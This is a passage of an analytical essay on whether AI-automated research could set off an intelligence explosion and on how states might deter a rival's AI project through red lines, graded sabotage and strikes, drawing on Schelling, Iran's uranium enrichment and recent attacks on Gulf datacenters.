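In Ord's analysis, there is no single starting point, but he stresses that a constant tenfold speedup would still bring many of the dangers of an explosion, even if the shape of the curve never changed. Progress would be steep rather than vertical, and a rival state would have nearly as much reason to fear it.

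He also concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Weak returns might later strengthen, or strong ones weaken, so the outcome depends on the whole future course of the relationship between AI capability and AI progress. Measured returns above 1 are some evidence of an explosion, but not proof. He recommends watching generation times as well, and suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report them.

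### What the companies have measured

So far AIs have taken over research work in stages. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff at first wrote their own code and documents, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that by 2026 the company's AI, Claude, was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent. The amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

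These figures measure code, and a laboratory can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. Anthropic's index of the research that Claude "leads" is more relevant. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. However, research that Claude leads can still be supervised, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product. Over the same period, the company found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress, though METR's review left some doubt about this finding.

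The bottleneck formula makes it less surprising that the share rose so much while the speed did not double. If AIs did 26% of the work at 100 times human pace and humans did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The comparison is rough, because Claude also helps with the research that humans lead. Still, it is a reason not to be reassured by the modest speedup, since the formula gives modest speedups until most of the work is automated.

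OpenAI's figures show less even growth. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. On his blog, Willison (2026) describes a chart from one of OpenAI's reports that tracks the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI. Spending was close to zero in February, reached about $150 by June, stayed there into July, and then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last rise came from staff gaining access to an unreleased model. If he is right, a new model can advance automation in a jump, though one far smaller than a jump straight to full autonomy. Both figures measure inputs to OpenAI's research rather than its output.

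Evidence about the quality of the work is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which AI made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for models released the year before. The leading models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, where the aim is to make something run faster or score higher, but they do badly on complex debugging. These results are hard to put on one scale, and benchmark problems are tidier than those that come up in training a real model.

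Estimates of the overall gain are even weaker, because most are self-reported. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about four times. One influential study of early-2025 tools found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues combine figures like these into a test of whether progress in AI could keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in chips or human staff. In their model it can if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

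- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows (the *r* of the earlier table);
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On that scale, the effect of better algorithms is about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each point gained on the index has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

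They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over those 16 points works out to 9% per point. The loop would then have a little under 60% of the strength it needs.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calibration, and small changes to it reverse the answer. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker. But 9% is an average over 18 months or so, and they expect the true figure to be rising. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have added about 19%, enough to pass the test. The figure for algorithms is also uncertain. They also list an estimate of tenfold improvement a year, which covers the whole process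 of building a model. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the required gain to under 8%, so the estimated 9% would already be enough. But research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold lately too, which would raise the required gain.

They sketch a second way to estimate the gain, from what laboratories spend. The gain is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how well a better model can substitute for more copies of an old one. Estimates from 2023 imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. At the higher value, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AIs to reach the threshold, and at the lower value slightly more than all of it. No laboratory has published the actual share. If this approach is right, a laboratory would reach the threshold as that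 share rises a little each quarter, and nothing in particular has to happen there on the day it does.

### Where the experts disagree

Informed people interpret this evidence very differently. Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he put some emphasis on "probably". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

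Some forecasts that seem to disagree are about different things. Jack Clark's 60% chance by the end of 2028 concerns the share of research that AIs are able to do. The forecasts METR published in August 2025 concern whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips with the efficiency of the algorithms that run on them, will triple by 2029. The median expert gave that a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Someone could accept both Clark's number and METR's by expecting AIs to become able to do the research but progress to speed up only moderately.

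The rest of the disagreement is real, and much of it is about chips. Better algorithms have helped most in the largest training runs. One study that Cunningham and colleagues rely on estimates the gain at 2.5 times a year at the frontier and 1.5 times at small scale. In an extreme case, new algorithms would be useless without bigger runs, and AIs working on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop making progress. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers kept buying more chips. If their employers stopped, researchers might look for, and find, algorithms that don't need larger runs.

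Data could be another obstacle, since some researchers attribute most of the progress in algorithms to better training data. Collecting it might be slow, or AIs might learn to produce it themselves.

AIs might also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a piece of low-level code that runs at half its maximum efficiency. AI can double its speed but can't improve it further. Several such improvements at once would produce a short burst of rapid progress, which they call a growth spurt. The first months of a growth spurt and of an explosion could look the same, which would make it harder for a rival to decide whether to sabotage a project.

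In another, slower loop, more capable AI earns more revenue and attracts investment, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues regard this loop as obviously under way at individual companies. It could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. Local opposition may slow it; developers cancelled at least 20 American datacenter projects in the first three months of 2026.

METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the nine economists, reviews the possible bottlenecks and finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them. The two economists say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ho and Whitfill attribute the wider disagreement to flawed data and models, and want experiments to settle it.

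The record up to the autumn of 2026 fits the gradual picture of automation. AIs have taken over more research with each release, and nobody has identified a release that changed everything. This is limited evidence against a later explosion, because we would expect a gradual record at this stage either way. In the bottleneck formula, a steady rise in the automated share of research produces slow gains at first and very large ones at the end. In the feedback model, a project that is about to accelerate looks much like one that is about to slow down.

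### From faster research to power

Even a sharp acceleration in research might not produce a sharp rise in power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AIs improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AIs improve fastest where a computer can check the result, as in programming and much of mathematics, so they might become superb at improving their own scores but remain ordinary at messier work. Weapons also take time to build, and Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

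The choice of measure can make the same progress look smooth or sudden. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly constant pace, which Ord notes sounds like steady progress. Because the rating scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. A government that followed the rating would be calmer than one that followed the odds.

Power can also jump while capability grows gradually. One fear is that AI will find a rival's nuclear submarines. Suppose a state keeps ten at sea and AI gives its opponent the same independent chance of finding each one. One surviving submarine is enough to retaliate, so the opponent has to find all ten.

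| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the chance of finding each submarine from 50% to 65% changes almost nothing, but raising it from 80% to 95% takes the deterrent from fairly secure to more likely lost than not. The change is sudden even though the search technology improves steadily, because an attacker has to find every submarine and the chances multiply. This danger also has no fixed connection to automated research. Searches that good might come from AIs that humans developed in the ordinary way, or they might never come, even after a full recursion.

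The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that states could defeat such searches with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In the example, countermeasures that cut the chance of finding each submarine from 95% back to 80% would restore most of the deterrent. But Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to launch in a crisis even if the fear was groundless.

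## Deterring a rival that advances in small steps

A state that wants something its rivals have forbidden can take it in steps too small to fight over. Strategists call this salami tactics. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, gives the example of a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, which doesn't quite count. When nobody objects, he stands up, then wades at the same depth, then goes a little deeper. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

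The tactic works because every commitment has a threshold below which it does not apply, and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. No government, for example, goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray over its border. A challenger can find the threshold by probing. If a trespass meets resistance, the challenger calls it an accident. Otherwise it repeats the trespass on a larger scale until it has set a precedent. *Credible Commitments* describes a hypothetical case in which the Soviet Union takes West Berlin this way without anyone having to admit to an invasion. Border clashes become the excuse for sending a division to keep order, Soviet forces cut the corridor to the city, and the East Germans then offer to supply the city.

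AI development has no event like a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", and Abecassis, in the MIRI critique, compares it to the problem that deterrence already faces in Ukraine and Taiwan. In his review *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney argues that the United States could increase its computing capacity and the size of its training runs slowly enough that China would never have a clear occasion to intervene.

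*Salami Tactics* (2021) models a state's decision to advance in small steps and finds five conditions that make it attractive: retaliation would harm the state that carries it out, reversal is unlikely, the gains are easy to take, the challenger can calm fears about what it will do next, and there is more to gain afterwards. AI development meets most of them. Retaliation could mean attacking a nuclear-armed state, destroying a datacenter does not erase what researchers have learned, and a company can present each new model as a better product. Advancing in small steps is in one respect easier with AI than with territory, because a developer builds on its own land with its own chips and takes nothing that anyone else holds.

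### Ten steps and one response

Suppose a rival plans ten steps that would each do a state 10 units of harm, and the state can stop the advance by accepting 30 units of harm. If the state weighs each step alone, it never responds, because 30 is more than 10, and it ends up suffering 100 units. It would respond at once if it instead compared 30 with the 100 units of harm from all the steps still to come.

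The second way of reasoning is plainly better, but it gives a weaker case for responding as the steps accumulate. If nobody can undo the harm already done, only future steps count in favour of responding. Before the fifth step 60 units remain, before the seventh 40, and before the eighth only 30, when responding no longer gains anything. A government that waits long enough therefore has no reason to respond, even though responding earlier would have been right.

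So small steps protect a rival from a government that looks ahead only when the response stops just the current step, the government doubts what the rival is aiming at, or the government cannot commit itself to act.

If the rival resumes after each response, the government loses 30 each time to avoid losing 10. A response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three steps. A corrupted training run might set an AI developer back by fewer than three, since engineers can return to a saved copy, while the loss of a large datacenter might set it back by more. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a determined rival without stopping it. A delay can still help, but mainly a state that uses the time to catch up or negotiate.

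Doubt about the rival's aims has a similar effect. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will take every remaining step, and suppose that otherwise it will stop after the current one. The expected harm is then 10 + 90*q*, which exceeds 30 only if *q* is above two-ninths, or about 22%. Such doubt often clears up with time, since a rival that takes a fifth step must have wanted more than four. But a company that only wants to sell better software buys more chips and automates more of its research every year, much as a company helping its government towards a strategic monopoly would. Another year of observation therefore does little to distinguish the two.

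A commitment to respond is hard to keep because putting off the response by one step loses only 10 units. Leaders who see more than 10 units of benefit in waiting (better intelligence, getting past an election, a chance that the rival changes its mind) will wait, and they face the same choice at the next step. After seven postponements, they have nothing left to gain from acting.

A government can try to avoid this problem by announcing in advance which step it will respond to. In the example, it would rather respond at any of the first seven steps than let the advance run to the end, so it could credibly draw a line at any of them. It would prefer the first, the rival would prefer the seventh, and neither has an obvious reason to settle on the fourth. If the government has chosen the fourth without saying so and the rival expects the seventh, they can end up in a conflict that both wanted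 to avoid.

### Lines that stand out

Schelling's answer to the problem of choosing among many possible lines was to look for one that both sides would find conspicuous. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post, reproduces long extracts from the chapter of *Arms and Influence* in which he develops the idea. Enemies who want to limit a war bargain mostly through their actions, which makes it hard to agree on detailed terms. Both can adopt a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, but under "some gas" each side would have a different idea of how much, where and against whom. Similarly, if the limit were ten nuclear weapons, either side could ask why not eleven. Rivers make good limits for the same reason "no gas" does, as the Yalu did in the Korean War. Where there is no river, even a line of latitude will serve, because it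 is on everyone's map. Schelling concludes that all-or-none distinctions are simpler than differences of degree.

A line of this sort does not need to mark a jump in danger. Schelling asks why a one-kiloton nuclear bomb should be so different from a kiloton of ordinary explosive, and answers that everybody knows it is. He thinks such thresholds rest on belief and expectation. If both sides expect a war to become more dangerous once someone uses a nuclear weapon, both will hesitate to use one, whatever the expectation is based on. Even if critics of MAIM are right that the danger from AI rises smoothly, with no obvious natural line, states could still agree to treat some point as special.

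Fully automated research is a reasonable candidate for a red line, because "no humans" has some of the simplicity of "no gas". Its weakness is that a laboratory could have people approve work that AIs have done and insist that this doesn't count, like an army that uses only a little gas.

Precedent also weakens the line. Schelling argues that not using nuclear weapons in the Korean War helped set them apart from other weapons, and that an American government that wanted to be free to use them later would have had reason to use them in Korea even without military need. The simplest line for AI research would have been to keep AIs out of it altogether, but companies crossed that line years ago and no one threatened them. Each further share of the work that AIs take over becomes normal too. In a hypothetical example of Schelling's, the United States lets the Soviet Union have California and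 then fights over Texas, and the Soviets could fairly complain that they had been all but promised Texas.

### Keeping the line vague

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but have never said how destructive it would have to be. No rival seems eager to test that threshold, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nobody has taken down the American power grid. They also contrast laws that rely on vague words like "reasonable" with tax law, which mostly avoids such words and which they consider unusually fragile.

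The tax comparison is apt because precise rules tell people exactly how far they can go. A rule that humans must take part in the research would allow the sign-off laboratory, while a vaguer rule against reckless automation would be harder to evade. But in tax disputes a court decides what "reasonable" means, both parties accept its ruling, and the penalty for a borderline mistake is usually small. Between two states, the one making the threat also judges whether the other has crossed the line, and a borderline mistake could lead to an attack on a datacenter.

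The power grid is a weaker example because a national blackout is conspicuous. Nobody knows exactly where the line lies, but everyone knows that a blackout is well past it, so the vagueness does little harm. If AI risk grows gradually, the worst outcome comes from one more small increase, with no event as obvious as a blackout to mark it.

Delaney gives a closer example. He notes that nobody can say exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. In his view, Russia is still deterred to some extent, because it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never respond. That seems right, but he claims only that deterrence slows Russia down. Russian aircraft still cross the border from time to time, and NATO can tolerate this because each aircraft leaves, and the alliance is in about the same position after the hundredth incursion as after the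 first. Gains in AI accumulate, so a state that tolerated a hundred small ones would face a rival that had all of them.

Ambiguity can also fail because the rival misreads it. Schelling discusses Quemoy, a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists. The Eisenhower administration said it might or might not defend the island, depending on whether an attack looked like a prelude to an assault on Formosa (Taiwan), so the line depended on what the attacker intended. The phrase "destabilizing AI project" draws a similar line, and a laboratory that thinks of itself as a software company may honestly believe the phrase does not apply to it.

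Making the line public may not help, because an adversary can ignore it, as Altman and Powers (2022) warn in *When Redlines Fail*, though they do not think states should give up redlines. A government whose redline is ignored must either act or let everyone see that it didn't mean what it said.

### Leaving the response to chance

Schelling offers another remedy for commitments that are ambiguous in detail. A state that cannot lay reliable tripwires can acquire a reputation for sometimes reacting when it need not. Like an occasional booby trap placed at random, this may have much the same effect in the long run. The idea is related to his "threat that leaves something to chance", which *Explaining Limited Conflicts* describes as a way for a state to raise the risk of war by giving up some control, without deciding to start one.

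Suppose that each step in AI development carries a 5% chance of provoking a response, whatever the step is. The chance that twenty steps provoke at least one response is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A rival that had to commit to all twenty steps at the start would take this risk seriously. But a rival that decides one step at a time faces only a 5% risk of a response at each step. If a step is worth 10 to the rival and it would lose 150 from a response, its expected loss from the step is 7.5, so it takes the step, and then the next one for the same reason. The high total risk does not change this calculation, because at each step the rival has already survived the earlier risks. To deter even the first step, a response would have to inflict a loss of more than 200.

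The result is different if the response also destroys what the rival has already gained. After five steps the rival has 50 units to lose on top of the 150, so a 5% risk means an expected loss of 10. That equals the gain from a sixth step, so the rival would stop at five. Random sabotage is therefore a better deterrent if it wipes out accumulated work, as stealing and deleting research might, than if it only adds a fixed penalty.

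In these examples, each step brings the same gain. A strategic monopoly would bring most of its value at the end, so a constant risk would give the least protection when the rival is most dangerous.

| Steps left to take | Chance of a response before the end, at 5% a step |
|---|---|
| 20 | 64% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 1 | 5% |

A rival that is one step from a monopoly is very unlikely to give up over a 5% risk of a response. The deterring state would have to make a response more likely with each step the rival took. This rising risk would suit a gradual danger better than a sharp line or a constant risk, provided the rival could tell roughly how high the risk had become.

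A long period without a response makes that harder. Even if each step really carries a 5% risk of a response, the rival has a 36% chance of taking all twenty steps without one. A rival that started out thinking the threat equally likely to be real or a bluff should then put the chance that it is real at only about 26%, and may start taking larger steps. Meanwhile, the other government may believe its warnings are as strong as ever.

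Critics of such models have also asked where the chance comes from. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* remarks that writers did not specify how things might get out of control. In a nuclear crisis, one can imagine frightened officers or armed aircraft in the wrong place causing an escalation that no government ordered. Sabotage of an AI project is more often a government's decision. A rival may still treat that decision as partly a matter of chance, since it depends on what spies reported and who has influence with the leader that week. But a leader who means to act at random has to approve an attack over a step no worse than the ones he let pass, and then explain why.

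### What happens when states try it

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) treats crises as a competition between a challenger that tries to make a gain unilaterally, by fait accompli, and an adversary that tries to prevent it. He rejects the view that crises are mainly contests in signalling resolve. The Dickey Center at Dartmouth College reports that he has since collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but states have continued to seize small areas and then try to avoid war. Miscalculated seizures have set off many of the wars since 1945.

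These findings support both sides of the argument about MAIM. The critics are right that ambitious states look for gains too small to fight over, and that a threat against a large attack does not automatically deter small ones. But many challengers in the same record wrongly thought a step was too small to provoke a response, so a government planning to reach superintelligence gradually could not count on its rivals to tolerate each step.

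NSI (2018), a set of slides on faits accomplis, argues that a clear statement of policy is not always enough and that tripwires are often the best tool. One example is West Berlin, where the small allied garrison could not have held the city, but an invader would have had to attack the garrison to take it. The slides also warn that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation. An AI project has no territory where foreign soldiers could be stationed. The nearest equivalent would be foreign inspectors at a datacenter, because expelling them would be a single visible act, unlike a gradual increase in automation.

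### Iran's enrichment of uranium

Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran is useful because uranium enrichment rises along a continuous scale. Wildeford and Delaney write in a footnote that states outside the recognised nuclear powers are forbidden to build a bomb, and that this line is also clear and visible, but Iran's neighbours and adversaries found it much less clear.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Centrifuges raise that share, and the same machines can make both reactor fuel and material for weapons. Most of the work is done at low enrichment levels. The table shows what share of the work of making weapons-grade uranium a state has already done at each level. The calculation uses the standard formula for enrichment work and assumes that 0.3% uranium-235 remains in the waste and that none is lost between stages.

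| Enrichment | Typical use | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Power stations | 67% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 89% |
| 60% | Very few civilian uses | 97% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

Enriching uranium for research reactor fuel takes nearly nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for a bomb containing the same amount of uranium-235, and no enrichment level marks a sudden change. Altman and Miller compare the lines that states might draw against a nuclear programme, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and ask how a determined government could exploit each. A test is unmistakable, but by then the government already has a bomb. It could assemble a weapon in an ordinary workshop, where outsiders might not notice. Enrichment happens earlier, in plants where inspectors can measure it, but a government could erode any particular limit in small steps.

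Israel set such a limit publicly in September 2012, when its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations. The line represented the amount of 20% enriched uranium that Iran would need to enrich further to make one bomb, which analysts put at roughly 240 kilograms. Over the following year, Iran stayed below that amount by converting part of its stock into material for reactor fuel. It also installed thousands more centrifuges, which the limit did not cover and which would let it produce the material for a bomb faster. A developer could similarly obey a cap on the number of AI copies but run each copy faster.

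Negotiators tried to address this by combining the quantities into one figure, the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, its stockpile at 300 kilograms and its working centrifuges at around 5,000. These limits raised the breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The 3.67% cap was useful because both sides had accepted it and inspectors could check it, even though, like one of Schelling's lines of latitude, it marked no physical boundary.

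The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed its limits, first on the stockpile and a few days later on enrichment. It then announced further breaches about every two months and described them as reversible. It reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. By the end of 2022 it had passed the amount in Netanyahu's drawing, and Israel had still not bombed its enrichment plants. By the spring of 2025 Iran held more than 400 kilograms of 60% uranium, enough for about nine bombs if enriched further, and American officials had for some time put its breakout time at a week or two.

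Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. It is hard to name a step that set off the attacks. Israel's government said that Iran was close to a weapon, whereas American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Attacking had also become less dangerous, because Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah the year before. In the ten-step example's terms, the harm still to come had not suddenly grown, but the harm the attacker could expect from responding had fallen below 30.

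President Trump had also given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement, and he remarked that the Israeli attack came on day 61. Schelling uses "deterrence" for threats meant to keep a rival from starting something, and "compellence" for threats meant to make it act or stop what it is already doing. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline because the rival can otherwise keep putting off compliance. A demand to stop a programme that has been advancing for years is closer to compellence, and a deadline can supply a clear threshold where gradual progress offers none. The same would apply to demands on AI laboratories that are already automating their research.

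A ceasefire followed on 24 June. The bombing had wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors could no longer say with confidence where the 60% enriched uranium was, and they still could not verify this at the end of 2025. Although the attack set the programme back, anyone deciding whether to attack again would know less about Iran's next steps than before.

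### A blurred trigger

Iran's experience is evidence that states sometimes respond to a gradual advance, but it also shows how poorly a threat can restrain one. Iran went from enriching uranium to under 4% to enriching it to 60% in less than two years without provoking an open war, and war later came at a point that Iran's leaders apparently had not expected. Other interests played a large part in the decision to go to war, which limits how much can be concluded from this single case.

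Gradual progress in AI would be harder to deter in some ways. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and experts on both sides can calculate a breakout time from the same formula, but there is no accepted way to calculate how far a laboratory is from a strategic monopoly. But an attacker might expect to set an AI project back further for the same effort, because today's largest datacenters stand in the open, while Iran buried its Fordow plant under a mountain.

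Delaney lists a rival's ability to advance in small steps among the reasons why China might not sabotage American AI. He nevertheless gives about a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. This estimate is a personal judgement, but it is reasonable not to treat the objection as decisive. A gradual rise in danger makes it less clear when MAIM calls for sabotage, but deterrence can still work as long as a response would undo or prevent several steps and the threatened state can see roughly how far its rival has come. If sabotage would deprive the rival of only the current step, the threat fails to deter even a government that reasons perfectly well about the whole advance.

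A state with a vague threshold for sabotage still faces an awkward choice. If it waits for full automation, which is conspicuous, it must tolerate everything short of that, including a laboratory where humans still sign off on the work but research moves at seventeen times the old pace. If it acts sooner, it must respond to a change hardly different from the one it accepted the month before, against a rival that may believe it has done nothing new.

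## The escalation ladder from espionage to strikes

A state that watches a rival advance in small steps has more options than doing nothing or bombing a datacenter. Hendrycks and colleagues call anything that disables or delays a rival's AI project a "maiming attack", and they arrange these attacks on an escalation ladder that starts with spying and ends in wider war. Graded responses seem to suit a danger that grows gradually, but they can only work if the milder attacks cause enough delay to matter and the rival understands why it is under attack.

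### The rungs

The ladder starts with espionage, which a government uses to learn what a rival laboratory is building, how far it has got and where an attack would do most harm. Spying can also be a response in itself, because a state that steals a model partly catches up without damaging anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a developer is unlikely to get far ahead if well-resourced states can steal its models. A rival learns little from being spied on, because it may not notice and because great powers spy on one another all the time. A government would go further if it found something alarming, or if it lost its sources and feared what it could no longer see.

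In covert sabotage, hackers or disloyal insiders slow a project by interfering with it in ways that look like ordinary faults. The attacker escalates if the delay is too short, or if the developer discovers the interference and stops it.

An overt cyberattack gives up concealment for a larger effect, such as taking a datacenter or its power supply offline. The developer knows at once that somebody wanted to stop it, even if it can't tell who. The effect may still be modest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. If the project is running again within weeks, the attacker has revealed its hostility and gained almost nothing.

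The next step is to strike datacenters or the power plants that supply them. Such strikes destroy equipment that takes months to replace and show the rival that the attacker will risk a war over the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think they are probably unnecessary, since they expect less violent methods to be enough. A state that had already launched a strike would escalate further if the rival continued the project elsewhere or retaliated.

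At the top of this ladder, states attack or threaten targets unrelated to AI to punish a rival whose project they cannot stop directly. Nuclear powers can escalate beyond this point.

Governments need not take the rungs in order. A buried datacenter would take years to build, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that other states could threaten unrelated assets long before it opened. Governments may also rank the rungs differently. A cyberattack that cuts power to a city's hospitals along with a datacenter could kill more people than a missile that hits a remote building, although the ladder places the missile higher. States therefore have good reason to agree beforehand on which attacks are more severe, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Their proposal to build datacenters far from cities would make strikes less deadly and therefore easier to order.

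### Disabling a project and sending a warning

Abecassis says in the MIRI critique that a ladder gives the rival a chance to back down before things get worse, and lets an attacker that doubts its weaker methods try them before using stronger ones. He adds that escalating step by step may also convince the rival of the attacker's determination.

On the lower rungs, an attacker's aim of keeping its access conflicts with its aim of delivering a warning, because covert sabotage works best when the engineers blame a fault, while a warning requires them to suspect sabotage. Suppose the engineers initially see a 10% chance that a foreign state is sabotaging them, and that ordinary faults ruin three training runs in ten while sabotage would ruin nine in ten. After one ruined run, they should raise their estimate to 25%. A second failure in a row raises it to 50%, and a third to 75%.

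The attacker could tell the other government privately what it had done. This could make retaliation less likely, because leaders who can keep an attack secret face less public pressure to respond. But they may want proof, since any state could claim credit for an accidental failure, and that proof would help their engineers find and repair the weakness.

An overt attack avoids the risk that the rival will miss the warning. But it also ends covert sabotage, because the developer then searches its systems and tightens its security. A government therefore has to decide fairly early whether it mainly wants to slow the project or to change the rival's mind.

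### How much delay covert sabotage causes

Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, is the best-known example of covert sabotage against a strategic programme. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and hid its effects from the operators, so Iran had no reason to take it as a warning while the worm was active. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A decade later, Iran enriched uranium to 60%.

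Abecassis doubts that a similar attack on AI hardware would do better. The chips vary in type and belong to different organisations, so one attack is unlikely to reach them all, and operators who notice it can limit the damage by switching off the power. He also expects developers to notice interference with a training run well before the run ends, because they track a model's performance closely during training. In both cases, he expects the attack to cause a delay.

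The delay may also become harder to repeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that AI improves partly through better algorithms and better chips, neither of which depends on any particular computing cluster. An attack on the largest datacenters could hold back the most advanced systems for a while, but researchers would learn to train similar systems with less equipment, or with equipment spread over many places, until they no longer needed the large datacenters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think it implausible that deterrence could halt progress permanently, but they see value in a temporary delay if people use it to develop better safeguards.

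### Evidence from tabletop exercises

Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players act as governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese sides have commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. In his experience, this slows both sides without stopping either. He has not yet seen even unrestricted cyberwarfare or physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he calls the games he has seen "a limited sample".

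Another reason to give the observation less weight than Stuxnet is that the organisers of a tabletop exercise usually decide how much damage an attack does, so a finding that sabotage only slows progress may just reflect what they already believed. The players' choices are more informative. They sabotaged each other repeatedly, and Abecassis describes the result as stable, which is mild evidence that low-level sabotage need not lead to war. Real leaders would have more to lose than the players did, which could make them more cautious or more easily provoked.

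The RAND Corporation has run exercises of this kind on a larger scale. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and academics. For part of this programme, Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios over about a year. These exercises test how people would decide in a crisis but cannot show whether sabotage would work.

One of the scenarios resembles the situation MAIM addresses. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which American participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required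 bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Others put safety first and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

How far a government escalates may therefore depend as much on what it believes about AI as on what its rival does. Two advisers could read the same intelligence report, and one could recommend a strike because they expect AI to bring a sudden, lasting advantage, while the other doesn't expect this and recommends negotiating. The participants in the RAND exercise also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had.

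### The attacks on Amazon's datacenters

Evidence about the higher rungs comes from the war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran responded the next day with drones, some of which it aimed at American-owned datacenters in the Gulf. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The attacks caused fires, structural damage and power failures, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, which protect against intruders but not air attacks.

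Recovery from the strikes has been slow. Over six months later, more than 130 computing services were still disrupted at Amazon's facility in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored five at each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently. A second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April, and EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) notes that Amazon has promised no further update on Bahrain before early 2027.

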